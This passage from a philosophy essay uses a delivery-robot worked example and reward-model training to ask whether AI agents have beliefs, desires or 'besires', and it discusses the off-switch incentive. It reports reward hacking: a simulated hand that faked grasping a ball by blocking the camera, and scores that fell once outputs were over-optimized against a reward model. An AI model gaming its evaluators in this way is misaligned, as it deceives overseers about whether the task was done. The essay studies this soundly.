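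Suppose the delivery robot arrives at flat 12 with a parcel. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the customer wanting it to ring the bell and 0.4 to her wanting quiet. Ringing is worth 10 to her if she wants a ring and −10 if she wants quiet. Leaving the parcel on the mat is worth 1 either way. The expected value of ringing is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is more than the 1 from leaving the parcel on the mat, so the robot should ring.

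It then notices that she has hung a towel over the bell. The robot's model of her behaviour gives this a probability of 0.9 if she wants quiet and 0.1 if she wants a ring. The probability that she wants quiet is now

0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.86

| Act | Worth if she wants a ring | Worth if she wants quiet | Expected value before the towel | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
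| Ring the bell | 10 | −10 | 2 | −7.1 |
| Leave the parcel on the mat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One observation has reversed the robot's choice. Lewis's proof doesn't apply to this robot, because the value of ringing is an average over degrees of goodness rather than the probability that ringing is good. The robot also couldn't use Bradley and List's construction, because it has to learn what would be good from a plain fact about the towel.

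To make an ordinary planner deliver more quietly, an engineer would have to change its reward function. Here a piece of evidence was enough, so the robot's belief about the customer appears to function as a desire.

But the numbers in the two middle columns stayed the same. The robot already preferred the mat on the supposition that she wanted quiet, and the towel made it likely that she did. People's desires often change like this. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) gives the example of a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if his hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Once he has phoned to ask, he adopts the preference that goes with the answer. We would not say that his belief about the fish has turned into a desire for white wine.

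A defender of besires might answer that the robot has no other desire for its belief to serve, only the rule of picking the act with the highest expected value, which every planner has. I think this overlooks whose wishes the robot serves. Suppose it also believes that the man in flat 30 loves the sound of doorbells. That belief doesn't make it ring at flat 12, because part of its program specifies that it works for the woman who lives there. An engineer could change this part so that the robot served the man, and it would then act differently on the same beliefs. A salesman's robot could likewise use the same probabilities to choose the best moment to disturb her.

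The robot therefore has a belief plus one fixed desire, to do what the customer wants. Swartzer quotes a human example from the philosopher David Brink, who keeps a promise because he believes that fairness requires it and he wants to be fair. Smith objected to this account of moral motivation that good people care directly about their friends, not only about doing whatever is right. A robot is better off without a direct attachment to doorbells or quiet, because it will then drop either aim when the evidence changes.

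If a machine served only one customer, and its designers had built her wishes into every calculation, it might have no separate part specifying whom it served. Its probabilities would then be closer to besires. An engineer could check by trying to use them for another purpose, such as predicting what the customer will order next.

The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to let the customer decide. If it could ask her silently and with no loss of value before it saw the towel, it would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, which is 4.4 more than it expects from ringing. After it sees the towel, asking is worth about 2.3, only 1.3 more than leaving the parcel on the mat. The advantage of asking disappears as the robot becomes certain. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues used the same reasoning in 2017 to argue that a machine that is unsure what a person wants can have an incentive to let her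 switch it off.

This incentive is only as good as the machine's hypotheses. If the customer wanted the parcel sent back, the robot in the example could watch her for a year without discovering this, because that is not one of its hypotheses. It would also draw the wrong conclusion from the towel if she had just hung it there to dry. In both cases the robot would pursue an unwanted aim even though its fixed desire was not at fault. The engineer would have to add the missing hypothesis in the first case and correct the robot's model of her behaviour in the second.

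### Reward models

Developers of language models use a simpler method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues developed in 2017 with simulated robots and video games. They show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better, then train a network to give each output a score. If the scores of *x* and *y* are *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*), the predicted probability that a person will prefer *x* is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

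A score difference of 2.2, for example, predicts that people will choose *x* about 90% of the time. If they choose it only half the time, the scores are wrong, and further training brings the scores closer together. At this stage the network, called a reward model, is a record of people's judgements and has a belief's direction of fit. The developers then usually freeze it and train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. When an output scores low, training now changes the outputs rather than the scores, so the same scores play the role of a desire.

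The reward model plays its two roles at different stages of training, and in both it is usually outside the agent. Once a language model has finished training, it no longer uses the reward model. If the developers later collect better ratings, they can correct the reward model quickly, but the language model will behave as before until they train it again. The robot with the parcel, by contrast, needed only to see a towel to change what it did.

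Some systems keep the reward model in use by generating several answers to each question and showing the user the one with the highest score. The reward model is then part of the agent, and its scores are belief-like states to which the system applies a fixed rule of picking the highest. Correcting the scores changes the system's choices immediately.

It is less clear what such a belief is about. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hold its gripper between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The people watching approved. The high score for this behaviour was correct as a prediction of their approval but wrong as an estimate of how well the hand was doing what they wanted.

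Training a system harder on the scores can make this worse. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained reward models on the judgements of a larger model, which stood in for people. When they optimized outputs against the reward models' scores, the larger model's scores for those outputs rose at first and then fell. An agent in an assistance game could treat a very high score as evidence of what people want that might be mistaken. A system that only maximizes the score can't do this, because it doesn't represent what people want as anything separate from the score.
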